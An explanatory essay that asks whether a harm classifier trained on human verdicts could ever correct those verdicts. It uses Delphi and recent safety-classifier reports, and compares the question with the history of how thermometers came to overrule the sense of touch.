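# Can a harm classifier trained on human judgment correct that judgment? The comparison with the history of thermometry

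## What would it mean for a harm classifier to correct the people who trained it?

A harm classifier is a computer model that takes a description of an act, message or situation and returns a score or label for how harmful it is. AI companies use such models to filter what people type into chatbots and what the chatbots send back. A classifier's output is based, directly or indirectly, on verdicts, which are human judgments that particular examples are or are not harmful.

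It is hard to see how a harm classifier could show that the people who trained it are wrong, because its developers build it to reproduce those people's verdicts and grade it by how often it does. When its verdict differs from theirs, the obvious conclusion is that the model has failed. Thermometers are a well-known precedent for a different outcome. People first trusted them because their readings roughly agreed with the feel of warm and cold, and later relied on them to show where that feel misleads. Whether something similar could happen with harm depends on what it would mean to "correct" a verdict, which is easier to see after looking at how verdicts get into a model.

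### From verdicts to a score

To build a harm classifier, developers first collect cases, such as chat messages, images, or one-line descriptions of something a person did. People called annotators label each case. Often several annotators label the same case, and the majority decides. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and the developers test the model on labelled cases they kept out of training.

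*Shieldstral* (2026), the technical report on a small safety classifier from the company Mistral AI, gives the arithmetic of the last step. The model receives a piece of content together with a yes/no question, such as whether the content promotes violence. It computes one number for "yes" (call it *y*) and one for "no" (*n*), and converts the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

s = exp(*y*) / (exp(*y*) + exp(*n*))

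If *y* is 2 and *n* is 0, the score is 0.88. The developers set a threshold of 0.5, so this content gets the label "yes". An operator could make the filter stricter or laxer by moving the threshold, which would change the labels but not the scores.

Training penalizes the model using the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeled answer, whether or not the annotator was right. If "yes" and "no" are the only answers counted, a score of 0.88 for "yes" gives a loss of about 0.13 when the label is "yes" and about 2.1 when it is "no".

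By 2026, people no longer supplied every label used to train harm classifiers. *GLiGuard* (2026) used human labels to teach its classifier the difference between safe and unsafe, but used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to sort the unsafe cases into 14 categories of harm. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) trained on automatic labels, then had three people judge each of 1,000 image-caption pairs. The automatic labels agreed with the human majority on 86% of captions and 81% of images. This check still treated the human verdicts as the standard. Mistral AI's team went further when assembling the 54.1 million training samples for Shieldstral. They had a language model re-judge public datasets and discarded samples whose existing label contradicted the model's classification. To the extent that people supplied those labels, the model's classifications already override human judgment. But the disagreement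 alone does not show whether the original label or the model was wrong.

### Classifiers that apply a written policy

To train a classifier on examples, developers label thousands of cases under a policy, and the model has to infer that policy from what the unsafe cases have in common. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this older method with a newer one, in which a language model takes the written policy and the content as input, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a conclusion. A gaming forum can write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and use it the same day, without retraining the model. Shieldstral offers similar flexibility through its questions. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* explains that this flexibility is useful because text that is harmless among security researchers may hurt the users of a mental-health service.

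A classifier that applies a written policy can still depend on human verdicts. gpt-oss-safeguard is based on an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. OpenAI also scored the released model against a "golden set" of reference labels. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger version got every label right on 46.3% of the test inputs when it had several policies to apply at once. The report also states that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

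The policy adds a standard that anybody can read. If the model and a moderator disagree about a post, a colleague can look up the rule and see which of them misapplied it. But even applying the rule perfectly can't show whether it defines harm correctly.

### Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI opened to the public in autumn 2021, is the best-documented attempt to build a model from ordinary people's moral verdicts. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the finished research. Delphi takes a short description of a situation and returns a class (good, bad or a matter of discretion) with a phrase such as "it's rude". Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, holds 1.7 million judgments that the team drew from four existing datasets. That total includes variants the team produced automatically by negating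 a judgment or adding context to an action. Most of the annotators were educated, white and American.

Delphi matched the annotators' labels 92.8% of the time on situations that were not in its training data, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 when given no examples. It also handled changes of context that reverse a judgment. For example, it labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

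However, the 92.8% is a rate of agreement with the annotators. If they had a blind spot that Delphi happened not to share, its score would go down.

Many of Delphi's departures from human opinion were plain faults. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that visitors to the public site soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from it. In other answers on the site, spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was acceptable, but spending $15 billion was wasteful. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* mentions that Delphi had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry. Other faults came from the limits of the annotator pool. For example, Delphi's output for eating with the left hand in India was "it is normal", though many people there find it unclean and offensive.

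Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi against a standard that came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights rather than from the annotators. They combined 38 rights from the declaration with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every denial as bias. Delphi failed on 1.3% of them. It failed most often, about 6% of the time, on statements about socioeconomic groups, especially poor and homeless people. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" lowered the overall rate to 0.2%, so some of the failures probably reflect actual conditions (poor people often cannot exercise such rights) more than any view that they ought not to have them.

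Jiang and colleagues had expected a problem with shared prejudice. Delphi's design follows a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to collect many people's verdicts on particular cases and look for a pattern. Rawls later held that principles of justice must also be able to correct those verdicts, with each adjusted until the two fit, a method called reflective equilibrium. In that spirit, the team tried two repairs. They took 78,131 queries from the public site, had annotators correct Delphi's answers, and retrained the model, after which failures on the human-rights test fell to 0.7%. They also combined Delphi with ten general moral rules, such as "do not kill", which raised accuracy on a set of deliberately difficult cases by 3.7% and lowered it on ordinary ones by 2.0%. But the correct answer to each difficult case was the majority vote of five annotators, so even with the rules,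 the model was still scored on how well it agreed with people.

### Three meanings of correction

Jiang and colleagues tried Delphi on situations that included letting a baby cry in the crib to teach them to sleep. Suppose an annotator thinks this is acceptable but, late in a long shift, misreads the sentence as a case of neglect and marks it harmful. A model fitted to that annotator's other labels gives the case a low harm score, and the annotator looks again and changes the label. Catching a slip like this isn't puzzling, because the annotator's own standard still determines the right label and the model has only flagged one that didn't meet it.

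Now suppose the annotator reads the sentence properly and still thinks the practice is harmful, while nearly everyone else in the pool disagrees. A model fitted to the whole pool will reproduce the majority's label. On a platform with an agreed policy, that may well count as correcting the annotator, whose job is to apply the common standard. It is much weaker evidence about whether the practice is harmful, because voting can correct one annotator's mistake but not a mistake that most of them share. An annotator from India who marked eating with the left hand as offensive there would have been outvoted in a mostly American pool, and the resulting model would have overruled someone who was right.

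The hard case is overturning a verdict that the whole group holds on reflection. Everyone in the pool has thought carefully about the crying baby, heard the objections and concluded that the practice does no harm, but the model still gives it a high score. Asking the same annotators to look again or vote will only confirm their verdict. If the model's output led them to notice something they had overlooked and change their minds, then they had not finished reflecting, and the case belongs with the slips.

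Such a disagreement alone is no evidence that the people are wrong. A defective model would also produce disagreements, and Delphi's public site produced many. The high score would count as a correction only if it had support from outside the model, such as records of how babies treated this way fared later, and if the people had some reason to accept that those records bear on harm. It would also have to be possible for all of these people to be wrong. That depends on what kind of thing harm is, and philosophers have argued for decades about the same question for right and wrong.

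### Can everyone be wrong?

Gilbert Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, compared two immediate judgments. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else turns a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat, and thinks that it is wrong. Harman granted that both observations depend on theories the observer already holds, but he argued that they differ in what is needed to explain them. The physicist's thought is evidence for protons only because the best explanation of it includes a proton that caused the trail. The children, the fire and the observer's moral upbringing explain the thought about the cat, and the actual wrongness of the act seems to add nothing to that explanation. If Harman is right and his point carries over to harm, verdicts about harm are evidence about the people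 who give them. A classifier fitted to those verdicts could describe a group's moral sensibility very exactly, but there would be no further fact about harm for it to get right.

Nicholas Sturgeon answered with a test, quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009): if an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would have obtained even if the assumption had been false. Sturgeon argued that Hitler would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews if he had not been morally depraved, so his depravity helps to explain the order. Sturgeon replied to the objection that Hitler's beliefs and desires do all the explaining by saying that having them is what made him depraved, according to the notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022). He admitted that a person with badly false moral assumptions would see wrongness where there was none, but said that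 a physicist with badly false physics would likewise see protons where there were none. Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, drew the parallel with measurement. Scientists routinely revise their measuring procedures in the light of new theory, and Boyd took their success in doing so as a sign that the theories are approximately true. Moral inquiry might improve on its starting points in the same way. Sturgeon and Boyd's shared position is called Cornell realism, and it holds that moral properties are natural properties, known through their causes and effects as scientific properties are. On this view, a verdict can be false however many people hold it. Boyd did not claim to have proved the view, and the parallel with science works only if the initial moral beliefs are already roughly true. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) adds that the view's defenders have struggled to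 make sense of genuine moral disagreement. Harm may be an easier case for them than wrongness, since a burn or a broken leg has effects that do not depend on anyone's opinion, though much of what annotators label as harmful is very different from such injuries.

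## How did thermometers come to overrule the sense of touch?

Temperature is a good case for examining Boyd's parallel with measurement. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, reconstructed the history of its measurement in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. NYU lecture notes with the same title list Chang's stages. At first, people had only the bodily sensation of hot and cold. They then built thermoscopes, which show whether one thing is hotter than another but have no numerical scale. Numerical thermometers came last, and their makers anchored them to freezing and boiling water, and later to steam.

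### From touch to the thermoscope

Galileo showed an early thermoscope to students in about 1603, according to a letter quoted in Bolton's *Evolution of the Thermometer* (1900). He took a glass bulb the size of a hen's egg with a neck as thin as a straw, warmed the bulb in his hands, and stood it upside down with the end of the neck in water. As the bulb cooled, the air inside shrank and water rose up the neck. Warming the bulb again pushed the water back down. In *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'* (The HPS Podcast), Chang explains that people thought such devices useful in the first place because the liquid moved when they felt the air get warmer or colder.

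In February 1615 Galileo's friend Francesco Sagredo wrote from Venice that the instrument measured the water of a local fountain as colder in winter than in summer, "although our feelings seem to indicate the contrary". He trusted the instrument, and had some reason to. He had watched three of them, all of different sizes, for a year, sometimes eight times a day, and their readings never differed by more than two or three degrees.

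But these instruments were open to the air, so the water in them also moved when the air pressure changed. The Conversation's *Doctors only started measuring body temperature 200 years ago* mentions that Galileo and Sagredo noticed irregularities but did not know about atmospheric pressure. Comparing the three instruments could not have revealed this error, because a change in air pressure would have moved the water in all of them the same way.

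### Two hands in one bucket

The best-known argument against touch uses three buckets of water, one hot, one cold and one lukewarm. Someone holds their left hand in the hot water and their right hand in the cold water for a while, then puts both into the lukewarm water. It feels cold to the left hand and warm to the right, but a thermoscope in the same bucket gives one reading.

The two sensations conflict even before anyone looks at the thermometer, but only if we assume that the water cannot be both warm and cold at once. Chang calls this assumption the principle of single value, which says that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. According to NYU's notes on Chang's second chapter, neither logic nor experience can justify it. When two readings of the same water differ, people conclude that at least one is wrong, never that the water has two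 temperatures, so no pair of readings could count against the principle. Chang admits (p. 92) that such principles might be false. Someone who rejected this one could say that the water is cold for the left hand and warm for the right, and then there would be no error to correct.

The argument also assumes that the water is equally warm throughout the bucket, which is easy to check by stirring the water or swapping the hands' positions. If the water still feels cold to the left hand on the other side of the bucket, the difference comes from the hands.

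A fair comparison between a thermoscope and two hands that have been in different buckets requires putting the instrument in both buckets too. Someone can warm it in the hot bucket, move it to the lukewarm one, wait, and mark the level of the liquid, then chill it in the cold bucket and repeat. If the liquid settles at the same mark both times, the reading depends on the water and not on where the instrument was before. The hands fail this test because the lukewarm water feels cool to the hand from the hot bucket and warm to the hand from the cold one.

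Chang prefers the thermoscope because its readings are more consistent than touch. But consistency is not enough, because a stick with a line painted on it gives the same reading in every bucket. The stick is useless because it does not respond to differences everybody can feel, such as that between the hot and cold buckets. The thermoscope responds to these differences, so its agreement with touch in the obvious cases is part of the reason for trusting its reading in the lukewarm bucket. Consistency is not enough for a harm classifier either. A model that uses a fixed formula gives the same message the same score every time, but so would a program that scored every message 0.5.

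### Respect and iteration

Chang calls this relation between an old standard and a new one the principle of respect. The new standard must broadly agree with the old one but may contradict it in places. People do not deduce the new standard from the old one or generalize from it. Chang asks only for "sufficient agreement" (p. 44), and explains that "sufficient" expresses an intention to follow the older standard as far as is plausible.

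The principle sets no minimum rate of agreement, and it doesn't show which standard is right where the two disagree. Delphi agreed with its annotators often enough that it might well count as respecting their judgment, but that is no reason to believe Delphi where it differed from them. There was more reason to believe the thermoscope, because its readings were consistent where the sensations in a person's two hands were not.

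Thermoscopes also illustrate what Chang calls epistemic iteration (p. 45), in which each stage of knowledge builds on an imperfect earlier stage and then helps to correct it. According to NYU's notes on the fifth chapter, the result can be enrichment, which keeps the earlier system but refines it, as when a scale gains precision, or self-correction, which changes the system's content. Chang's everyday example of self-correction is a person who looks through scratched glasses and sees the scratches on them.

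Iteration from an imperfect starting point doesn't guarantee improvement. On the podcast, Chang gives the example of alchemy, which led to a dead end, though it produced some valuable discoveries.

### Why touch errs

The case against touch became much stronger once people could explain its mistakes. One cause is adaptation. In 1846 the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber argued that the body does not register heat as a thermometer does. *Making Sense of Temperature in Early Psychophysics* (Christensen, 2014) summarizes his idea that the body registers changes up or down from a zero point, the temperature of the body or skin. Lukewarm water therefore feels cold to a hand from the hot bucket, which has a high zero point, and warm to a hand from the cold bucket, which has a low one. Adaptation could also explain Sagredo's fountain. If the water's temperature changes less over the year than the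 air's, the water will feel warm to a hand chilled by winter air and cool to a hand warmed by summer air, even if the water is warmer in summer.

Another cause is the rate at which heat leaves the skin. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, gives the example of a block of metal and a block of wood left outside on a winter night. In the morning they have the same temperature, but the metal feels colder. When skin at temperature *T*₁ touches a thick block at temperature *T*₂, physics gives an approximate temperature for the surface where they meet:

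T = (e₁*T*₁ + e₂*T*₂) / (e₁ + e₂)

Here *e* measures how readily a material gives up or takes in heat (the square root of the product of its conductivity, density and specific heat). In standard units it is roughly 1,200 for skin, 13,600 for steel and 500 for oak. If the skin is at 33°C and both blocks are at 5°C, the skin's surface drops to about 7°C on the steel but only to about 25°C on the oak.

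The sensation therefore carries useful information, though not about the temperature of the block. Marzetta, in *Engineering and Construction Manual For an Instrument to Make Burn Hazard Measurements*, points out that a hot metal surface is more likely to injure someone than a plastic surface at the same temperature. The manual describes a device that estimates how hot the skin would get, because surface temperature alone, which is what an ordinary thermometer measures, is a poor guide to the danger.

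Moving air misleads touch in a similar way, because it feels cooler than still air at the same temperature. In 1710 an experimenter tested this by blowing air from bellows at the bulb of a thermometer. The bellows had been lying next to the thermometer for hours, so both were equally warm, and the reading did not change.

Without such explanations, a disagreement between a hand and a thermometer doesn't show which is wrong. The explanations let people predict when touch will mislead, in which direction, and when it is fairly reliable, such as when the same hand compares two glasses of water in quick succession. This reasoning is partly circular, because scientists used thermometers to work out how heat flows between bodies. But people can check for adaptation without an instrument. If they leave both hands in the lukewarm bucket, the difference between the two sensations gradually fades.

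Norsen objects that touch was never mistaken. How warm a thing feels depends on its temperature, but also on its material, texture, size and movement, and on the warmth of the person touching it. A thermoscope isolates one of these factors. On this view, Chang sees an error only because he does not clearly separate felt warmth from temperature. The Italian physician Sanctorius, an early user of the instrument, wrote in 1614 that when people feel colder than it indicates, the difference is a sign of moisture in the air.

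Norsen is right about the sensations, since no argument can stop someone from feeling cold. But people also draw conclusions from what they feel, such as that the fountain is warmer in winter, and those conclusions can be false. The thermometer corrected the conclusions without changing the sensations. For the same reason, a measurement could correct an annotator's label of "harmful" only if the label is a claim about what the message does to people, not just a report of how it felt to read.

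### Points that had to stay fixed

Early thermometers were often marked in degrees, but a degree on one had no definite relation to a degree on another. The astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman marked them by his own standards. Two users could compare readings only if both could reproduce the same fixed points, which are events assumed to always occur at the same temperature.

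Experimenters suggested many different fixed points for thermometers. Sanctorius used snow and a candle flame. In 1688 the French writer Joachim Dalencé proposed freezing water and melting butter. Isaac Newton used melting snow and blood heat in 1701, and in about 1727 John Fowler used freezing water and the hottest water a person could bear with a hand held still in it.

Experimenters could test whether a fixed point was fixed by using a thermoscope, which shows changes in temperature without assigning numbers to them. They could put one into melting ice many times and see whether the liquid returned to the same mark. Using a thermometer would have made the test circular, because its scale depends on fixed points.

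Blood heat is a poor fixed point by modern standards. Gänger (2025), in *38°C*, reports that studies since the 1990s have found a normal adult oral temperature below the 37°C physicians settled on in the mid-1800s. Either the old measurements were flawed or human bodies have cooled.

Boiling water looked more promising, but Newton had already found that it began to boil at 33 degrees on his scale and boiled vigorously at 34 or slightly more. In 1776 the Royal Society of London set up a committee, led by the chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish, to settle the matter. According to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, even the best thermometers of the time disagreed by several degrees Fahrenheit about where water boils. The committee could deal with two of the causes. Because the boiling point changes with air pressure, the committee recommended a standard pressure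 of 29.8 inches of mercury. The mercury in a thermometer's stem can also be cooler than the mercury in the bulb, so the committee recommended surrounding the whole thermometer with boiling water or steam.

Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher on the committee, had found a problem that was harder to fix. The water became more than a degree hotter between the first bubbles and the most violent boiling. De Luc suspected that the early bubbles came from air dissolved in the water, and wanted to know when water without air would boil. Boiling and shaking the water seemed to remove the air, but putting a thermometer in let air back in. So he started again with the thermometer already in the flask and shook it for four weeks, putting it down only when he slept, had business in town or needed both hands. At normal atmospheric pressure the water reached 112.2°C before it boiled, so purifying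 it had made its boiling point less useful as a standard.

The boiling point also depended on the vessel. In the 1810s the French chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.232°C in glass but at 100.000°C in metal. Dropping powdered glass into the glass vessel lowered the boiling point to 100.329°C, and iron filings lowered it to 100.000°C. Chang has repeated the comparison on film. In *Experiment 2*, water in an ordinary glass beaker goes above 100°C at full boil, while water in a beaker with many fine scratches on the bottom stays below 100°C.

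Cavendish's solution was to keep the thermometer out of the water and expose it only to the steam in a closed vessel. De Luc doubted that this would help, because the steam rises through the water in bubbles and he expected its temperature to vary with the water's. An experiment by François Marcet in 1842 supported Cavendish. When the water was above 105°C, the steam was only a few tenths of a degree over 100°C. Physicists could also explain why 100°C was special. At that temperature the pressure of water vapour equals normal atmospheric pressure, so bubbles can grow against the air pressing on the water.

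Even the temperature at which steam condenses turned out to depend on dust. In 1880–81 the Scottish physicist John Aitken showed that dust-free steam can cool below the expected temperature without turning back into water. The steam point had seemed fixed because ordinary air is dusty and nobody had thought to filter it. Similarly, the air normally dissolved in water had helped keep its boiling temperature steady.

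Chang concludes that scientists must manufacture fixed points if nature does not supply them. Investigators established the steam point by removing the causes of variation they could control, correcting for those they could measure, such as air pressure, and ignoring the small differences that remained, so it is not an arbitrary convention. Touch could not have helped with any of this, since nobody can feel the difference between water at 100.000°C and 101.232°C.

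### How much did thermometers owe to touch?

People knew that something can be hotter than it feels before they had thermometers. In *The history of 'temperature'*, John McCaskey rejects the popular account that people had only their skin to go by until they learned the difference between being hot and feeling hot from the thermometer. Even prehistoric kiln operators checked the heat with test pieces and by the colour of the clay. Blacksmiths relied on the colour of hot metal and on the melting points of known materials, and cooks watched for butter to melt or oil to sizzle.

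McCaskey also finds that the invention of the thermometer did little to change the concept of temperature. The word originally meant a mixture of qualities, especially opposite ones such as hot and cold. Daniel Fahrenheit's reliable instruments of the early 1700s mattered more, as did William Thomson's later effort to make the degree a true unit of measurement. Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, also places an important change long after the invention. Sherry argues that the chemist Joseph Black's work, around 1760, made it possible to distinguish instruments that measure how much hotter one thing is than another from those that only rank things by heat.

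Norsen gives the early instruments more credit than McCaskey does. He argues that the modern concept of temperature, a single thermal property separate from material and texture, emerged when users in the 1600s tried to make sense of readings that conflicted with what they felt. The two accounts partly concern different things, because McCaskey follows what people called "temperature" and Norsen follows the idea that the word now expresses. But when a thermoscope first contradicted someone's hand, people already knew that feelings of heat could mislead, and they had evidence about heat, from the kilns and forges McCaskey describes, that did not depend on how anything felt. This weakens the claim that thermometers derived all their authority from touch before overruling it.

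Doctors were slow to trust thermometers over touch. Gänger writes that thermometers had been available since the late 1600s but played little part in diagnosis until the mid-1800s. Even then, sceptics thought the hand "a more sensitive and delicate instrument". By 1870 the Brazilian physician João Vicente Torres Homem was warning colleagues that a doctor who judged warmth by hand might easily be deceived.

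The thermometer succeeded in medicine partly because it gave better evidence about fever and partly because the meaning of "fever" changed. Physicians had recognized fevers by several signs, including heat, a quick pulse, weakness, chills and what patients told them. The new medicine defined fever as a temperature above 38°C. A thermometer could show that a physician had misjudged how hot a patient was, but not that a physician who used the older definition was wrong to call a cooler patient feverish. Gänger also finds that accuracy was only one reason the new standard spread. Doctors and governments outside Europe admired German medicine and saw the thermometer as a sign of modernity.

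Instrument makers rarely used feelings of warmth to set their scales. According to the Encyclopaedia Britannica of 1797, the top of the early Florentine scale represented the heat of the sun in Florence, and workmen often drew the scale as they pleased. The Florentine makers wrote that they could get one of their thermometers right only by repeated trials, changing the bulb size, tube width or liquid. Newton's blood heat was the temperature of a body, not a report of how warm anything felt. The clear exception is Fowler, who used the hottest water a person could bear, but only to set one point on the scale.

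Touch gave people their first idea of what thermometers were meant to measure, and a rough check that the liquid moved in the right direction. But nobody calibrated thermometers to match thousands of people's reports of how warm they felt. Developers do something very close to that when they train a harm classifier on human verdicts.

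## How were thermometers tested when nobody knew the true temperature?

Fixed points gave instrument makers two marks on the tube, one for melting ice and one for steam. They still had to number everything in between. Most divided the distance into 100 equal parts, which amounts to this formula, where *L* is the height of the liquid:

t = 100 × (*L* − *L*₀) / (*L*₁₀₀ − *L*₀)

The formula is right only if the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree, and liquids differ in how evenly they expand. According to NYU's notes on Chang's second chapter, when a mercury thermometer reads 25, 50 and 75, an alcohol thermometer reads 22, 44 and 70, and a water thermometer reads 5, 26 and 57. All three agree at 0 and 100 because their makers calibrated them at those points. The mercury readings are evenly spaced because the comparison uses round numbers on the mercury scale, so their spacing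 is not evidence that mercury is more accurate.

Water was easy to rule out as a thermometer fluid. It is densest at about 4°C (Machin, 2024, *Evolution of temperature measurement*), so ice-cold water shrinks at first as it warms. A water thermometer can therefore fall while its surroundings are getting hotter, which anyone could notice with a thermoscope. Mercury and alcohol both rise steadily, so choosing between them was harder.

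### The problem of nomic measurement

Suppose someone wants to measure a quantity X, such as temperature, that nobody can observe directly. They have to infer it from something they can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference requires a law that gives X for each value of Y, written X = f(Y). To test the law, they would need to compare values of Y with the corresponding values of X, but the law is their only source of values for X. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "concerning laws"). The same problem arises in inferring harm from a classifier's score.

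A second thermometer doesn't solve the problem, because its readings depend on another untested law. If mercury reads 50 and alcohol reads 44, at least one of the laws is wrong, but the readings don't show which.

The problem exists only for people who think there is a true temperature to find. NYU's notes list three ways of avoiding it: saying that each type of thermometer defines its own kind of temperature, that people may choose any instrument as the standard, or that they should choose the one that makes the laws of physics simplest. On any of these views, different readings from mercury and alcohol thermometers do not really contradict each other.

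### Mixing hot and cold water

De Luc, who had shaken a flask for four weeks to rid water of air, wanted to produce temperatures that he could calculate in advance. He mixed hot and cold water in known proportions. If no heat escapes, the heat that the hot water loses equals the heat that the cold water gains:

m₁ × c × (T₁ − T) = m₂ × c × (T − T₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the weights of hot and cold water, T₁ and T₂ are their temperatures, and T is the temperature of the mixture. The specific heat, c, is the amount of heat that warms a unit weight of water by one degree. It appears on both sides and cancels, so T is a weighted average of T₁ and T₂. A correct thermometer should therefore show 50° for a mixture of equal weights of water at 0° and 100°, and 75° for three parts of boiling water to one part of ice-cold water.

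De Luc published his results in 1772, using a scale with 80 degrees between freezing and boiling. In a mixture with a calculated temperature of 40, the thermometers gave these readings:

| Liquid in the thermometer | Reading |
|---|---|
| Mercury | 38.6 |
| Olive oil | 37.8 |
| Camomile oil | 37.2 |
| Thyme oil | 37.0 |
| Saturated salt water | 34.9 |
| Alcohol | 33.7 |
| Water | 19.2 |

The mercury thermometer's reading was never more than 1.4 degrees from the calculated value in mixtures from 5 to 75 degrees. De Luc concluded that "nature gave us this mineral for making thermometers".

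However, c cancels only if it is the same for hot water as for cold. Suppose hot water needs 4% more heat per degree than cold water does. A mixture of equal weights of water at 0° and 100° would then settle at about 51° instead of 50°, so a thermometer that read a degree too low would seem more accurate than a perfect one.

The English chemist Dalton, in *New System of Chemical Philosophy* (1808), thought an error of this kind had misled De Luc. Like many of his contemporaries, Dalton believed that heat was a fluid, called caloric, and that a body's capacity for holding it could change. Hot and cold water shrink by about one part in 90 when mixed, and he argued that this shrinkage must squeeze out some heat and make the mixture warmer than the average. In De Luc's equal mixture, the thermometer read about 119°F, below the calculated mean of 122°F. Dalton thought the true midpoint between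 freezing and boiling might be as low as 110°F on an ordinary mercury thermometer. He wrote that such mixtures were of little use for finding the true mean until someone settled whether water's capacity for heat changes with temperature.

People disagreed even about the direction of De Luc's error. The French mineralogist René-Just Haüy, who held a different theory of caloric, had concluded in 1803 that the mixtures must be cooler than De Luc calculated. If Haüy was right, mercury's low readings might have been closer to the truth than De Luc's calculations.

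Dalton also melted two ounces of ice in 60 ounces of water (counting the vessel as two ounces), in separate trials with the water starting at 212°F, 130°F and 50°F. Melting the same weight of ice should always take the same amount of heat. But when Dalton calculated that amount from mercury readings, it came to 176.5 degrees in the hottest water, 150 in the middle case and 128 in the coldest. He inferred that a degree at the top of the mercury scale represents less heat than a degree at the bottom. But an error of one degree in the final reading changes the calculated amount by 31 degrees, so small errors, such as heat lost from the hot water to the room, could explain much of the difference.

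Dalton proposed a new scale, mainly because it would make several laws simple. On this scale, mercury expands as the square of the temperature above its freezing point, and water as the square of the temperature above the point where it is densest. Steam pressure and the volume of a gas both grow by a constant factor for each degree, and a cooling body loses a constant fraction of its excess heat in each unit of time. Dalton thought that so many regularities were almost enough to establish the scale. But the regularities came from a few sets of measurements, and he had designed the scale to fit some of them.

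By 1848, experiments had shown that specific heats vary. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory*, Thomson concluded that a temperature scale could not be based on equal additions of heat.

### Why gases looked better

In 1802 Gay-Lussac and Dalton independently found that different gases expand by the same fraction when warmed by the same amount. Many physicists took this as a sign that the expansion of gases depends on heat alone, while the expansion of liquids also depends on the attraction between their particles.

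In 1821 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to prove that an air thermometer is correct. He assumed that the pressure of a gas, P, comes from the caloric in its molecules repelling the caloric in their neighbours, and that temperature, T, is the density of the caloric in the space between them. If ρ is the density of the gas and q is the caloric in each molecule that is free to repel, his assumptions give:

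P = K₁ρ²q² and T = K₂ρq²

Dividing one equation by the other gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT, where K₁ and K₂ are constants. If the pressure stays the same, the density ρ must fall as T rises, and the volume grows in exact proportion to T. The air in a thermometer would then expand linearly with temperature, as the makers of air thermometers had assumed.

The algebra is sound, but the proof depends on caloric, which physicists later abandoned. The agreement between gases can't replace the proof. Chang points out that even if temperature alone controls how a gas expands, its volume could still follow a curve rather than a straight line. If every gas followed the same curve, gas thermometers would all agree on the wrong temperature.

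### Regnault's comparability

The French physicist Victor Regnault wanted a test that did not depend on any theory of heat. The French government had ordered him to measure the quantities that matter in steam engines, and he needed a thermometer he could trust well above 100°C. He argued that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another in the same circumstances. He called this comparability. It requires no assumption about specific heat or caloric. It relies only on the principle of single value, which in this case means that a bath has only one temperature, so two different readings of it cannot both be right.

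Mercury thermometers failed the test. In his results of 1847, Regnault compared mercury in four kinds of glass with an air thermometer. He had set each instrument to agree at 0°C and 100°C. Above that, the mercury thermometers read higher (+) or lower (−) than the air thermometer by these numbers of degrees:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Ordinary glass | Green glass | Swedish glass |
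|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| 200 | +1.25 | −0.30 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| 250 | +3.00 | +0.05 | +1.85 | +1.44 |
| 300 | +5.72 | +1.08 | – | – |
| 350 | +10.50 | +4.00 | – | – |

The thermometers contained the same mercury but were made of different glass. A glass bulb also expands when heated, making room for some of the mercury, so the height of the column depends on both materials. Ordinary glass expands about a seventh as much as mercury, so differences between glasses visibly affect the reading. Air expands about 20 times as much as mercury, so the glass matters much less in an air thermometer.

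Regnault's air thermometers kept the air at a constant volume and measured how its pressure rose. He compared two of them, one filled with air about three-quarters as dense as the air in the other. They agreed exactly at 95.57°C and differed by 0.17 degrees near 156°C, 0.04 near 239°C and 0.29 near 340°C. The two mercury thermometers differed by more than six degrees near 340°C.

Regnault also compared air with other gases. Machin notes that hydrogen gave the same temperatures as air. But a thermometer filled with sulphur dioxide, then called sulphurous acid, differed from the air thermometer by 0.46 degrees near 137°C and by almost three degrees near 320°C. Thomson explained that sulphur dioxide was one of the gases that are close to condensing. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C.

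Regnault's method had an apparent flaw. Some of the air in his instruments sat in thin tubes outside the heated bulb, and he measured that air's temperature with mercury thermometers, the type he had just discredited. Chang defends this on several grounds. The tubes held little air, so an error in its temperature would have barely affected the result. They were also much cooler than the bulb, and mercury thermometers agree well with air thermometers up to 100°C and a little beyond. Finally, Regnault was testing whether the complete instruments agreed, regardless of how he had obtained their readings.

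Regnault's test was easier to interpret than De Luc's. When a thermometer disagreed with De Luc's calculation, the instrument might have been wrong, but so might the assumption that no heat escaped or that specific heat is constant. The French physicist Pierre Duhem later generalized this point, arguing that an experiment can count only against a group of hypotheses, never against one alone. Regnault removed as many of the other hypotheses as he could. Chang calls this approach minimalist overdetermination, because it involves measuring the same thing more than once while assuming as little as possible. It does not always give an answer, since every type of thermometer might have failed, or two types might have passed while disagreeing with each other.

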